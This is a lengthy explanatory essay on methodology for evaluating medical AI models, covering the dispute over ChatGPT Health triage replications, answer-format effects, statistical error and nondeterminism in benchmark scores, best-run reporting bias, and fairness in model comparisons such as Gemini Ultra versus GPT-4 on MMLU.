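A smaller test on this case and a ketoacidosis case suggested that requiring a letter answer caused the errors, at least for GPT-5.2. When the model had to answer with a letter, it was right in 5 of 10 runs. Telling it to use only the message, ask no questions, or stay under 150 words made no difference. When it could answer in free text, it was right in all 10 runs.

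But the replicators wrote this asthma case themselves. On the original symptoms-only asthma vignette, with the original prompt, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 16 variants. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7, despite its perfect score on the new case. Forcing models to answer with a letter also didn't always cause failure on the new case. When the researchers rewrote it as a minimal patient message, all five models chose the emergency letter in every run. The 0% to 24% scores therefore show that a forced letter can cause a large failure, but they don't explain ChatGPT Health's errors on a different vignette.

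### The original vignettes in four formats

For the second replication, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 60 vignettes that Ramaswamy's team had released. They also rewrote each vignette as a message a patient might send, keeping the facts the same. A physician checked the rewrites, and Fraile Navarro's team replaced eight.

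Combining two wordings with two answer formats gave four conditions. The middle columns show accuracy on all 60 vignettes, and the last two show under-triage on the four emergency vignettes.

| Wording | Accuracy, letter | Accuracy, free text | Under-triage, letter | Under-triage, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 80.6% | 17% | 35% |
| Patient message | 84.4% | 78.7% | 21% | 50% |

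This time free text did worse. With the original wording, the difference was negligible. Free text scored 80.6% on a single run of each case, and letter answers scored 81.4% on the matching run. With the patient messages, letter answers scored 5.7 points higher than free text, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Patient wording did not lower accuracy when the models answered with a letter, so the overall loss appeared only when patient wording was combined with free text.

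The loss also varied by model. Claude Opus lost 9.2 points and GPT-5.3 Instant lost 7.5 when the original format was replaced by patient messages with free text, while GPT-5.4 and the two Gemini models changed by less than a point.

When the models had to answer with a letter, they sent three of the four emergency cases to the emergency department every time. They under-triaged the fourth, symptoms-only asthma, in 8 of 12 runs with the original wording and in 10 of 12 with the patient message. ChatGPT Health also did worst on this case in the original study, though the overall under-triage rate was much lower in the replication.

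The 17% and the original 51.6% aren't directly comparable because the second replication used only the reference version of each vignette, in which the patient is a white man and there is no outside opinion or obstacle to care. According to that replication, ChatGPT Health's own answers to those versions were below D in one case out of four.

The omitted variants may matter for some models. In a separate check of the original symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all eight variants without a friend's opinion but in only one of the eight that included one. A test limited to the reference versions would have missed this failure, which occurred in a condition the Mount Sinai team had deliberately included.

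### When "be seen today" counts as a miss

In free text, every under-triaged reply to the emergency vignettes was graded C, and none was graded lower. The typical reply to the symptoms-only ketoacidosis message identified the likely condition and told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or could not be checked.

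The researchers told the judge models to grade the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies. "Be seen today" fits C better than D, so the reply counted as a miss even though it directed patients with high readings to the emergency department. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

Even with that instruction, the judges disagreed about such replies. In the condition with the original wording and free text, the models gave six replies to the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case. One judge graded one of them as an emergency recommendation, and the other graded five as such. Across all four emergency vignettes, the under-triage rate in that condition was 46% by one judge's grades and 25% by the other's, and the published 35% is the average of the two.

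Whether C was the wrong grade is partly a medical question. Ketoacidosis is an emergency by definition, and a patient who remembers only "be seen today" might wait too long. But a person with established type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose meter, and the vignette omitted the reading, so asking for it is a sensible first step.

The replicators' clinician, who didn't know which model had written each reply, reviewed one sampled reply to each of the two symptoms-only emergencies and judged both replies appropriate and safe. The clinician also disagreed with the D label for the asthma vignettes. The original labels came from three physicians who relied on published guidelines and agreed closely with one another, so one clinician's disagreement doesn't overturn them. Each set of judgments came from the team whose study depended on it. Independent emergency physicians could help settle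 the matter by grading the vignettes and replies without knowing about the dispute.

Conditional advice was also common outside these four vignettes. A keyword search of 720 free-text replies found that 60% made more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. The original study's format ruled out both conditional advice and questions, while the replication allowed them but ended the test before the patient could reply.

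### Why the result reversed

Free text scored 6.4 points higher than the restricted format on the March cases but 3.1 points lower on the original vignettes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues offer three explanations for the difference. First, the March cases contained less information, and some of the messages left out measurements. Second, the March comparison removed both the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) and the requirement to answer with a letter, so either change could have raised the score. Third, judges had to assign each free-text answer to one of four triage levels, which could cause sound conditional advice to be counted as an error.

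The last explanation accounts for the lower free-text score on the original vignettes, but not for the reversal. In both studies the researchers read letter answers directly and used judge models to grade prose, so grading should have penalized free text in March too. Missing measurements couldn't create a gap by themselves, because both March conditions used the same messages. The format may still matter more when a case gives few details.

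The asthma case contributed little to the March average. In the main comparison, the models missed it in 13 of 850 restricted responses, so correcting every one would have added only 1.5 percentage points. The system prompt, the other cases and the different model versions are still possible causes, and the data aren't enough to separate their effects.

The March paper's title began *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. The current title replaces "drives" with "shapes" and "not" with "not only". The reversal was one reason the researchers weakened their claims. They now say their earlier claim that natural interaction corrects triage failures does not hold in general.

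The design also couldn't support the stronger title. Models wrote a new reply for each format, so a model that chose D as a letter and wrote "be seen today" in prose may have given different advice, or the judge may have recorded similar advice differently. The paper acknowledges this but in places still describes the advice as identical across formats, which its evidence doesn't show. The original format allows a partial check because each letter came with a written explanation. Judges could grade the explanation without seeing the letter, and any disagreement between the two would come from the grading or the choice of letter, not from a separate run.

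### Looking inside smaller models

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) used the same 60 vignettes to look for the source of the format effect inside three small open models. On patient messages, Gemma 3 4B scored 55.0% when it had to answer with a letter and 71.7% in free text. The larger Gemma 3 12B did worse in free text, scoring 71.7% compared with 81.7% when it had to answer with a letter. Qwen3-8B also did worse in free text, by 6.7 points, but that difference could be due to chance.

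The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency. They measured how well it worked by the probability that it ranked a random emergency above a random non-emergency, where 0.5 is chance. While the models were reading the case, this figure was between 0.95 and 1.00 in both formats. Just before the answer, it fell to about 0.87 for the smaller Gemma, 0.82 for the larger one and 0.5 for Qwen. The researchers conclude that the strongest signs of the format effect appear when the model selects an answer, not when it reads the case.

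The experiment's design guarantees part of that result, because the instruction to choose a letter came after the case. These models process text from left to right, so the instruction could not affect how they processed the case. The paper acknowledges this and reports further checks. The signal weakened by similar amounts in both formats, so the weakening alone can't explain why the answers differed. When the team altered internal features linked to the format in Gemma 3 4B, at most 2 of 60 answers changed. The study therefore shows where differences appear but does not identify their cause.

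A behavioral test was more informative about the smaller Gemma. Reassigning the letters to different options raised its forced-letter score from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its free-text score, so most of its apparent difficulty with letters came from how they were originally assigned. The same change barely affected the other two models.

Conditional advice explained little in these models. Both judges agreed that the larger Gemma avoided choosing a level in four cases, Qwen in two and the smaller Gemma in none. The larger Gemma's four replies still counted as correct under the four-level grading. The judges' measure is stricter than the keyword search that found conditions in 60% of the larger models' replies, because a reply can contain a condition and still make a clear main recommendation.

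### Triage instructions and extended thinking

The replicators also tested whether a better prompt would help. They told the models to reason like an experienced frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon the patient had to be seen. They ran each model once on the 60 patient messages, and it chose one of four levels of care for each message.

GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 88.3%, the highest accuracies in the paper. Gemini 3 Flash scored 73.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7%. The six models averaged about 82%, using the results without extended thinking for the two Claude models, below the 84.4% they averaged with a plain request for one letter. The instruction may suit some models much better than others, but the comparison is rough because reasoning settings differed and it relies on a single run.

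Extended thinking, a reasoning mode in Anthropic's models, lowered both Claude scores under this instruction. Opus fell from 86.7% to 81.7%, a difference of three cases, and Sonnet fell from 85.0% to 83.3%, a difference of one. The declines occurred mainly because the models recommended overly urgent care when they had only symptoms to go on. The researchers hypothesize that combining a long instruction with long reasoning makes models more likely to recommend urgent care.

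Extraction errors occurred here too. An early version of the program that extracted the models' answers mishandled text formatting, which made some models appear to over-triage. The published scores use a corrected version.

### What nobody has tested

The replications tested general models through the developer API, not ChatGPT Health. The Mount Sinai team tested the consumer product, which ran a version of GPT-5 mini at the time. A product can also have its own instructions and safeguards, so the low under-triage rates of larger models don't show that ChatGPT Health would have done better in another format. OpenAI may also have changed the product since January.

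The original study also found that ChatGPT's banner linking to a suicide and crisis hotline appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had a method in mind, it appeared in all 16 variants without lab results and in none of the 16 with normal lab results. The banner is part of the platform and is separate from the model's choice of letter, which is the subject of the dispute. The replications didn't examine the banner.

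Under-triage also occurs outside the original prompt. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on other respiratory questions. Of 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. The cases and methods differ too much to confirm or refute the 51.6% figure, but the results make it hard to attribute all such errors to forcing models to answer with a letter.

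Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to either replication. Neither their argument that messy real-world input would worsen performance nor OpenAI's argument that follow-up questions would improve it has been tested on ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose an experiment in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance, let the model ask questions, and grade only the final recommendation. In the ketoacidosis case, the model would ask for a glucose reading, receive it, and then recommend whether the patient should go to the emergency department.

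## Seeds, sampling and statistical error

Repeating a test reduces the error from run-to-run variation, but not the sampling error from the choice of cases. More runs of the four emergency vignettes in the ChatGPT Health study would therefore not have shown how ChatGPT Health performs on a fifth emergency.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two in a formula for the variance of an average score:

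Var(score) = (V + W/K) / n

Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of times the model answers each one. V measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, and W measures how much its answers to a single question vary. Adding questions reduces the contribution of both to the total variance, while adding runs reduces only W's contribution. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. Compared with one run, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

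### How far apart two scores must be

For a single run graded right or wrong, V + W equals p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 90% on MedQA's 1,273 questions has a standard error of 0.84 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 88.4% to 91.6%. The difference between two independent scores near 90% has a larger standard error, √(0.84² + 0.84²) = 1.19 points, so the scores must differ by about 2.3 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

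If both models answered the same questions, a paired comparison is more sensitive. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, contribute nothing to the gap. Suppose model A alone is right on 60 questions and model B alone is right on 35. A leads by 25 questions, or 2.0 points, and the standard error of that lead is

√(60 + 35 − 25²/1,273) / 1,273 = 0.0076, or 0.76 points

The 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the lead is distinguishable from zero, which it would not have been with the unpaired method. Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. If A and B had disagreed more often, with one model alone correct on 160 questions and the other alone correct on 135, the same 2-point lead would have a standard error of 1.35 points and could easily be due to chance.

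*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) used a paired test to compare Google's small Gemma 3 model with MedGemma. Only MedGemma was right on 231 questions and only Gemma on 144, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. The study also tested retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval corrected 156 of Gemma's wrong answers but made 145 of its correct answers wrong, and the net gain of 11 is well within what chance would produce.

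Clinical studies often use far fewer questions than MedQA. The table assumes a score of 90% throughout.

| Questions | Standard error | 95% interval | Gap needed between two independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,273 | 0.8 points | 88.4–91.6% | 2.3 points |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 87.4–92.6% | 3.7 points |
| 222 | 2.0 points | 86.1–93.9% | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 84.1–95.9% | 8.3 points |

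Scores near the middle of the range are even less certain. A model that scores 70% on 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 79%, and another model would have to score nearly 13 points higher or lower for the difference to be statistically significant.

The row with 222 questions matches the size of a real study, *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025). Reviewers judged 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic, compared with 31.5% of GPT-4o's. If this were the only comparison, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But the study compared four chatbots, which makes six pairs, and a fluke is more likely across six comparisons than in one. After the standard correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was no longer significant. The study treated the chatbots' results as independent, but all four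 answered the same questions, so a paired test might have shown more clearly whether the two differed.

Miller estimates that, under fairly typical assumptions and with paired analysis, a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time. The questions also have to be independent. When several concern the same passage or patient, a model that misunderstands the passage may miss them all, so they carry less information than the same number of independent questions. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error.

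### Where run-to-run variation comes from

The most obvious source of variation between runs is a temperature above 0. Shuffling the answer options or the solved examples for each run adds more, as it did for Grok 4 in Warner and colleagues' tests.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce variance, unless the evaluator wants to know how the model performs at that temperature. On a true-or-false test where the model's probability of answering correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 1, a temperature of 1 gives a variance between questions (V) of 1/12 and an average variance within questions (W) of 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. W falls to 0, but V rises to 1/4. The score from a single run is as uncertain as before, and averaging repeated runs no longer reduces that uncertainty.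 Lowering the temperature can also bias the score. If the probabilities range evenly from 1/3 to 1 instead, the expected score rises from 67% to 75% when the temperature drops from 1 to 0.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight common tasks with settings that should have removed all randomness. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs.

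Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces differences between repeated runs to rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. A typical program computes (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the processor divides up its sums. The same question can therefore produce slightly different token probabilities at a busy hour and a quiet one. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterward builds on the new token.

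Engineers can prevent this by making the processor add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but this slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its version, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's. Evaluators can choose the slower method if they run an open model themselves, but usually not if they test a commercial model over the internet.

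Some commercial providers also insert the current date into a hidden part of the prompt, so what the model reads can change from day to day. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine open models on general benchmarks with every date in 2024, changing nothing else. On MMLU, a model's best and worst dates differed by 2.3 points on average. This exaggerates the difference between two ordinary days, since it compares the extremes of a whole year. The test also seems to have been small, because most of the MMLU gaps are multiples of 0.35 points, which suggests about 285 questions. A gap of 2.1 points would then be six questions.

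For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation of the score was less than a point for each of four sources of variation. It was 0.78% of the average score across dates, 0.75% across orderings of the options, 0.61% across batch sizes and 0.48% across types of graphics card.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 over one week in December 2025, with the temperature at 0 and reasoning off. Two runs on the same day always produced the same score, but scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, varied by up to 4% between days. They attribute this variation to the date. Their experiments with open models show that the date alone can change a score, but OpenAI controls GPT-5.1, and another unannounced change that week could have contributed.

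### How much repeated runs differ

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on all of MedQA ten times at each of three temperatures. The table gives some results for medically tuned models on the five-option version of MedQA.

| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Questions with the same answer at least 9 times in 10 |
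|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama3 | 0.7 | 73.3% | 0.4 points | 89% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3 8B | 0.3 | 71.7% | 0.3 points | 88% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3 8B | 0.7 | 70.1% | 0.7 points | 60% |
| BioMistral 7B | 0.7 | 32.9% | 1.1 points | 34% |

Overall accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. Raising the temperature lowered Bio-Medical-Llama's accuracy by less than 2 points, but the share of questions it answered consistently fell from 88% to 60%.

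On a benchmark this long, sampling error is the larger problem. MedLlama3's score has a standard error of 1.24 points after one run, and averaging ten runs would lower it only to about 1.18. Repeated runs help much more on a short test with an erratic model. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. To choose the number of runs, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) suggests a pilot of 100 random questions with ten runs each. The evaluator estimates V and W from the pilot and stops adding runs once W/K is small compared with V.

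Scores on free-text tasks can vary more between runs. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests whether models back up clinical claims with exact quotations, ran the same questions three times. On its headline measure, GPT-5.4 scored 75.6, 81.3 and 78.5, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7. Claude Sonnet 5's scores ranged from 36.4 to 40.6. Each run included hundreds of claims, but many came from the same replies, so one badly sourced reply could lower the score through several claims.

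In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a system reviewed the medication of 190 patients ten times each, and 27 patients received highly consistent reviews. The judge model that scored the reviews was about five times as consistent as the system, so grading noise explains little of the variation.

Buskila (2026) reports a more reassuring result in *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*. Five models answered 100 consumer health questions ten times each. The wording changed from run to run, but a measure of similarity in meaning averaged between 0.94 and 0.97 out of 1. But such measures can miss clinically important differences. Two long replies that differ only in whether to take a tablet once or twice a day would probably score as almost identical.

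The best-known study of seeds, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), tested nine small reasoning models on mathematics with 20 different seeds. One benchmark, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The paper describes standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, but the 15 is probably the range between the highest and lowest scores. The standard deviation of independent runs on 30 problems is largest when the model has a 50% chance of solving each one, and even then it is only about 9 points. The highest standard deviation in the paper's main AIME'24 results is 8.9.

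That is still enough to reverse a ranking. DeepSeek's R1-Distill 1.5B averaged 28.7% over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. DeepScaleR, which another team made by training it further, averaged 37.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a single run of each would put the weaker model ahead about 15% of the time. Averaging ten runs of each would make a reversal on these 30 problems very unlikely. DeepScaleR's improvement held up in the retest, but several others did not. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% over R1-Distill, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured averages of 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% for the three versions, none significantly better than the original.

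One recommendation is to use at least ten seeds on small benchmarks. R1-Distill's score on a 500-problem mathematics test had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so running many seeds matters much less for an exam as long as MedQA than for a set of 30 clinical cases.

### Reporting the best run

Reporting only the best of several prompts or seeds rewards luck, and the size of the bias can be estimated. Suppose five prompts are equally good, and each would score 80% on an unlimited supply of questions. On a particular 100-question test, their scores scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected maximum of five independent draws from a bell curve is 1.16 standard deviations above the average, so the best score will be about

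80 + 1.16 × 3 = 83.5%

The winning prompt's 3.5-point gain is all luck, though the evaluator may credit the prompt. With ten tries instead of five, the expected gain rises to 1.54 standard deviations. The best of ten R1-Distill seeds on AIME'24 should score about 36%, nearly as high as DeepScaleR's average.

A held-out set removes the bias because the evaluator chooses the prompt before seeing how it does on those questions. Luck on the first 100 questions does not carry over to the next 100, so in this example the winning prompt's expected score falls back to 80%. If one prompt really is better, the held-out score still includes that advantage. Nori and colleagues checked Medprompt this way, holding out a fifth of each benchmark. The held-out score stays unbiased only if the evaluator doesn't use it to choose again. It is also less precise, since a fifth of MedQA's test set is about 255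 questions, and a score of 90% on those has a standard error of 1.9 points.

In the hidden-date experiment, an evaluator could have reported each model's MMLU score for whichever date in 2024 made it highest. That would have been selecting from pure noise, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a date that raised a model's score on one benchmark was no more likely than chance to raise it on another. The best date's apparent advantage would have vanished on new questions.

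### When an average hides an unreliable model

Suppose two models both average 80% on a 100-question test. The first always gets the same 80 questions right. The second has an 80% chance of getting any question right, independently on each try, so a patient who asks it a question once can't tell whether that try produced a wrong answer. If each model answers every question five times, the first gets all five answers right on 80 questions, while the second does so on only about 33, because 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

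Worst-of-n scoring measures this kind of unreliability. The evaluator scores n replies to each question, keeps only the lowest score, and averages these minimums across questions. HealthBench includes such a test, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on it drops by a third. For o3, which averaged 0.60, that would leave about 0.40. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported major improvements in worst-case performance from its newest models at the time, but acknowledged that more work was needed.

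Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, collected ten replies to each of 60 clinical cases at a temperature of 1.0. When they counted only the worst of the ten, the score of MedGPT, a Chinese medical model, fell by about a third, while the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B fell by about two thirds. DeepSeek-R1 dropped to around 0.4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 0.1. MedGPT scored well above the others, but its developer, Medlinker, employs several of the study's authors, so an independent test would be more convincing.

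Errors by the judge probably account for some of these drops. A worst-of-n score tends to select replies that the judge underrated, and a best-of-n score has the opposite bias. If ten replies are equally good and the judge's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest score will on average be about 0.15 below the true quality. Worst-of-n results are therefore hard to interpret without measuring how consistently the judge grades the same reply.

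*PhysicianBench* (2026) tests newer models as agents that carry out tasks in electronic health records, and counts how many tasks each model completes in all three of its runs. GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of tasks in an average run but only 28.0% in all three. If every task had an independent 46.3% chance of success in each run, only about 10% would be completed in all three, so GPT-5.5 evidently completes some tasks reliably and others rarely. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each completed 18.0% of tasks in all three runs, 10 points below GPT-5.5. The published percentages suggest a benchmark of 100 tasks, in which case the standard error of that difference would be about 6 points in an unpaired comparison. A paired test, which requires knowing which tasks each model completed, might show whether the lead is real.

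## What makes a comparison fair

In December 2023 Google announced that its new model, Gemini Ultra, was the first to outperform human experts on MMLU, a general exam. On its product page, Google listed scores of 90.0% for Gemini, 89.8% for the experts and 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, the previous record holder. Google disclosed in a footnote that the prompting techniques differed. Gemini had written 32 chains of reasoning for each question, while GPT-4 had answered once after seeing five solved examples.

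Google's *Gemini*, the technical report on the model, also compares the two under the same settings. GPT-4 led under three of the four.

| Setting | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| Immediate answer, no reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Vote among 32 reasoning chains | 85.0% | about 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
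| 32 chains with Google's routing rule | 90.0% | 87.3% | Gemini by 2.7 |

OpenAI had published GPT-4's score of 86.4%, and Google measured the model's other scores. That may be why GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points in the first row but only 0.2 in the second, although the model answers without reasoning first in both settings.

Only the routing rule puts Gemini ahead. Under this rule, Google's program took the most common answer if enough of the 32 chains agreed. If they didn't, it discarded them and used the model's immediate answer. Google chose the required level of agreement separately for each model, using validation questions. Compared with a plain vote, routing changes only the questions on which the chains disagree, so

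gain = u × (a − v)

where u is the share of such questions, and a and v are the accuracy of the immediate answer and of the vote on those questions. Gemini gained 5.0 points. If u was 30%, for example, its immediate answers must have beaten the vote by about 17 points on those questions. They must also have trailed the vote by nearly 9 points on the other 70%, because routing beat immediate answers by 6.0 points overall. Gemini's two ways of answering evidently failed on different questions, and routing exploits that. GPT-4 gained almost nothing from routing beyond what the plain vote gave it.

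Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, replied about a week later. Using Medprompt, the method that had taken it past 90% on MedQA, GPT-4 scored 89.1% on all of MMLU. Raising the number of calls per question from five to 20 increased the score to 89.56%. Microsoft then built Medprompt+, which also runs each question with a simpler prompt and chooses between the answers partly by GPT-4's confidence in each. With this method GPT-4 scored 90.10%, compared with Gemini's 90.04%. The difference is about eight of MMLU's 14,000 questions, far too few to show which model is better. Outsiders could not yet repeat the result, because Medprompt+ needed answer probabilities that OpenAI's public service did not provide.

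The two companies' measurements of GPT-4 ranged from 84.2% to 90.1%. That gap of about 6 points is wider than the 3.6-point lead on Google's product page. The Decoder's *Microsoft puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra again, using Google's own tricks* called Google's message "somewhat misleading" and concluded that the two models were level.

Microsoft also reran GPT-4 on other tests from Google's report, mostly with plain prompts. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Google listed 74.4% for Gemini and 67.0% for GPT-4, taking the GPT-4 score from an earlier publication. Microsoft measured 87.8% for GPT-4 with a zero-shot prompt. Some of that 21-point increase may come from a newer version of GPT-4 rather than from the prompt. An evaluator who copies a competitor's published score may therefore be comparing a new model with an old one.

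### Four meanings of "fair"

Every row of the MMLU table is fair in the sense that both models got the same treatment, but which model does better depends on the row. Evaluators may mean any of four things when they call a comparison fair.

| Comparison | What each model gets | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Matched settings | The same prompt, format and limits | Which model does best in this particular setup |
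| Best effort | The settings that suit it best | Which model can do best after tuning |
| Matched compute or cost | The same budget | Which model gives more right answers for the money |
| Intended use | The users, information and interface it will have in practice | Which model helps these people most |

Most leaderboards test every model with the same settings. This makes a test easy to repeat and spares the evaluator from deciding how much effort to put into tuning each model's setup. But a shared prompt can favor one model, as HELM's usual prompt favored o3-mini over Claude 3.7 Sonnet on MedCalc-Bench. Google's routing rule also favored Gemini, even though Google applied it to both models and tuned it for each. The evaluator still has to choose which settings to match, and on MMLU that choice determined which model scored higher.

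Aali and colleagues made a best-effort comparison, giving each model its best prompt. This prevents a model from losing because of a prompt that no competent user would keep. But it favors whoever tunes longest, and it also favors lucky results unless the final score comes from held-out questions. A developer may spend months on its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's, and readers see only the final scores. Microsoft's team took "a couple of days" to bring GPT-4 from clearly behind Gemini to level with it, so Google's lead was partly due to how little work had gone into GPT-4's prompts.

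Anyone who pays for millions of queries has reason to prefer a comparison at equal cost. The AI Security Institute's curves of score against token budget allow this comparison at any budget they cover. The result of an equal-cost comparison depends on what the evaluator counts. Medprompt reached 89.56% with 20 calls per question, fewer than Gemini's 32 chains, but that count leaves out Medprompt's preparatory calls, and calls to different models differ in length and price. A tight budget also favors models that reason briefly.

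OpenAI appealed to intended use when it objected that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations with follow-up questions. A test under those conditions comes closest to measuring what a hospital or health ministry needs to know. It is also expensive, and slow enough that developers have often replaced the model by the time the results appear. A clumsy interface can make a good model perform badly, and a result from one clinic may not hold in another. The appeal to intended use is also easy to abuse, because every test differs from real use in some way and a developer can always blame a bad result on the difference.

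### Default scores and lower bounds

The maintainers of Inspect Evals and the evaluators at METR follow nearly opposite practices. Abbas and colleagues, who maintain Inspect Evals, use what they call "unelicited" responses, with no prompt engineering or special scaffold for any model. They argue that the best techniques vary from model to model and that nobody has the computing power to try them all. They concede that a default prompt may suit some models better than others, and that their policy keeps each model from reaching its full potential.

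"Unelicited" is slightly misleading, because a plain prompt is a setting too. But the policy is sensible for a collection of more than 70 evaluations, many written by volunteers. Even a consistent default takes work. The maintainers compare each new implementation with published results and investigate any difference of more than 5%. Such differences are fairly common, because researchers often leave out details such as the temperature.

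In its guidelines, METR tells evaluators to fix spurious failures and keep improving the setup before they conclude that a model can't do something. A score obtained this way is best read as a lower bound, because a better scaffold might show that the model can do more. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) evidently did not think they had found the models' limits in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's study of how long a task AI agents can handle, since they list better elicitation and more inference compute among the ways to improve their measurements.

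The difference makes sense because METR wants to find out whether a model could do something dangerous, so underestimating its abilities is the worse mistake. For someone choosing a model for a clinic, overestimating them is worse, since the clinic may never reproduce the tuned setup.

Lower bounds are not enough to rank models. If model A can score at least 80% and model B at least 85%, A may still be more capable. Default scores can rank models, but only for the default prompt.

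### Physicians have settings too

Researchers who compare a model with physicians also have to decide which physicians take part, how long each one gets, and whether they may look things up or call a colleague. These choices can matter as much as the prompt. Kwa and colleagues timed people fixing real problems in METR's own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. AI agents succeeded about as often as expected from the contractors' times, but less often than expected from the maintainers' times.

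Microsoft's research on its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, compared models with physicians under two sets of rules. The first set comes from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exercises. The physician or model starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a single diagnosis. The Gatekeeper, a language model with the full case file, reveals a finding only on request. If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result, so that a missing result doesn't show that the test was irrelevant. Another model judges the diagnosis, and a program estimates what the visits and tests would have cost.

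MAI-DxO is a scaffold in which one language model plays five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the costs and one checks the others' work. The panel then decides whether to ask a question, order tests or give a diagnosis.

The second version appeared in Science in October 2026, with newer models and a group of physicians who could look things up. The table combines the 2025 results with 2026 accuracy figures from Antipov's *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (2026) and costs from DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026).

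| Version | Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| 2025 | o3 with MAI-DxO | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| 2025 | o3 with several MAI-DxO panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 2025 | Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| 2026 | GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| 2026 | GPT-5 with MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| 2026 | GPT-5 with MAI-DxO and a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
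| 2026 | Physicians without references | 22.3% | – |
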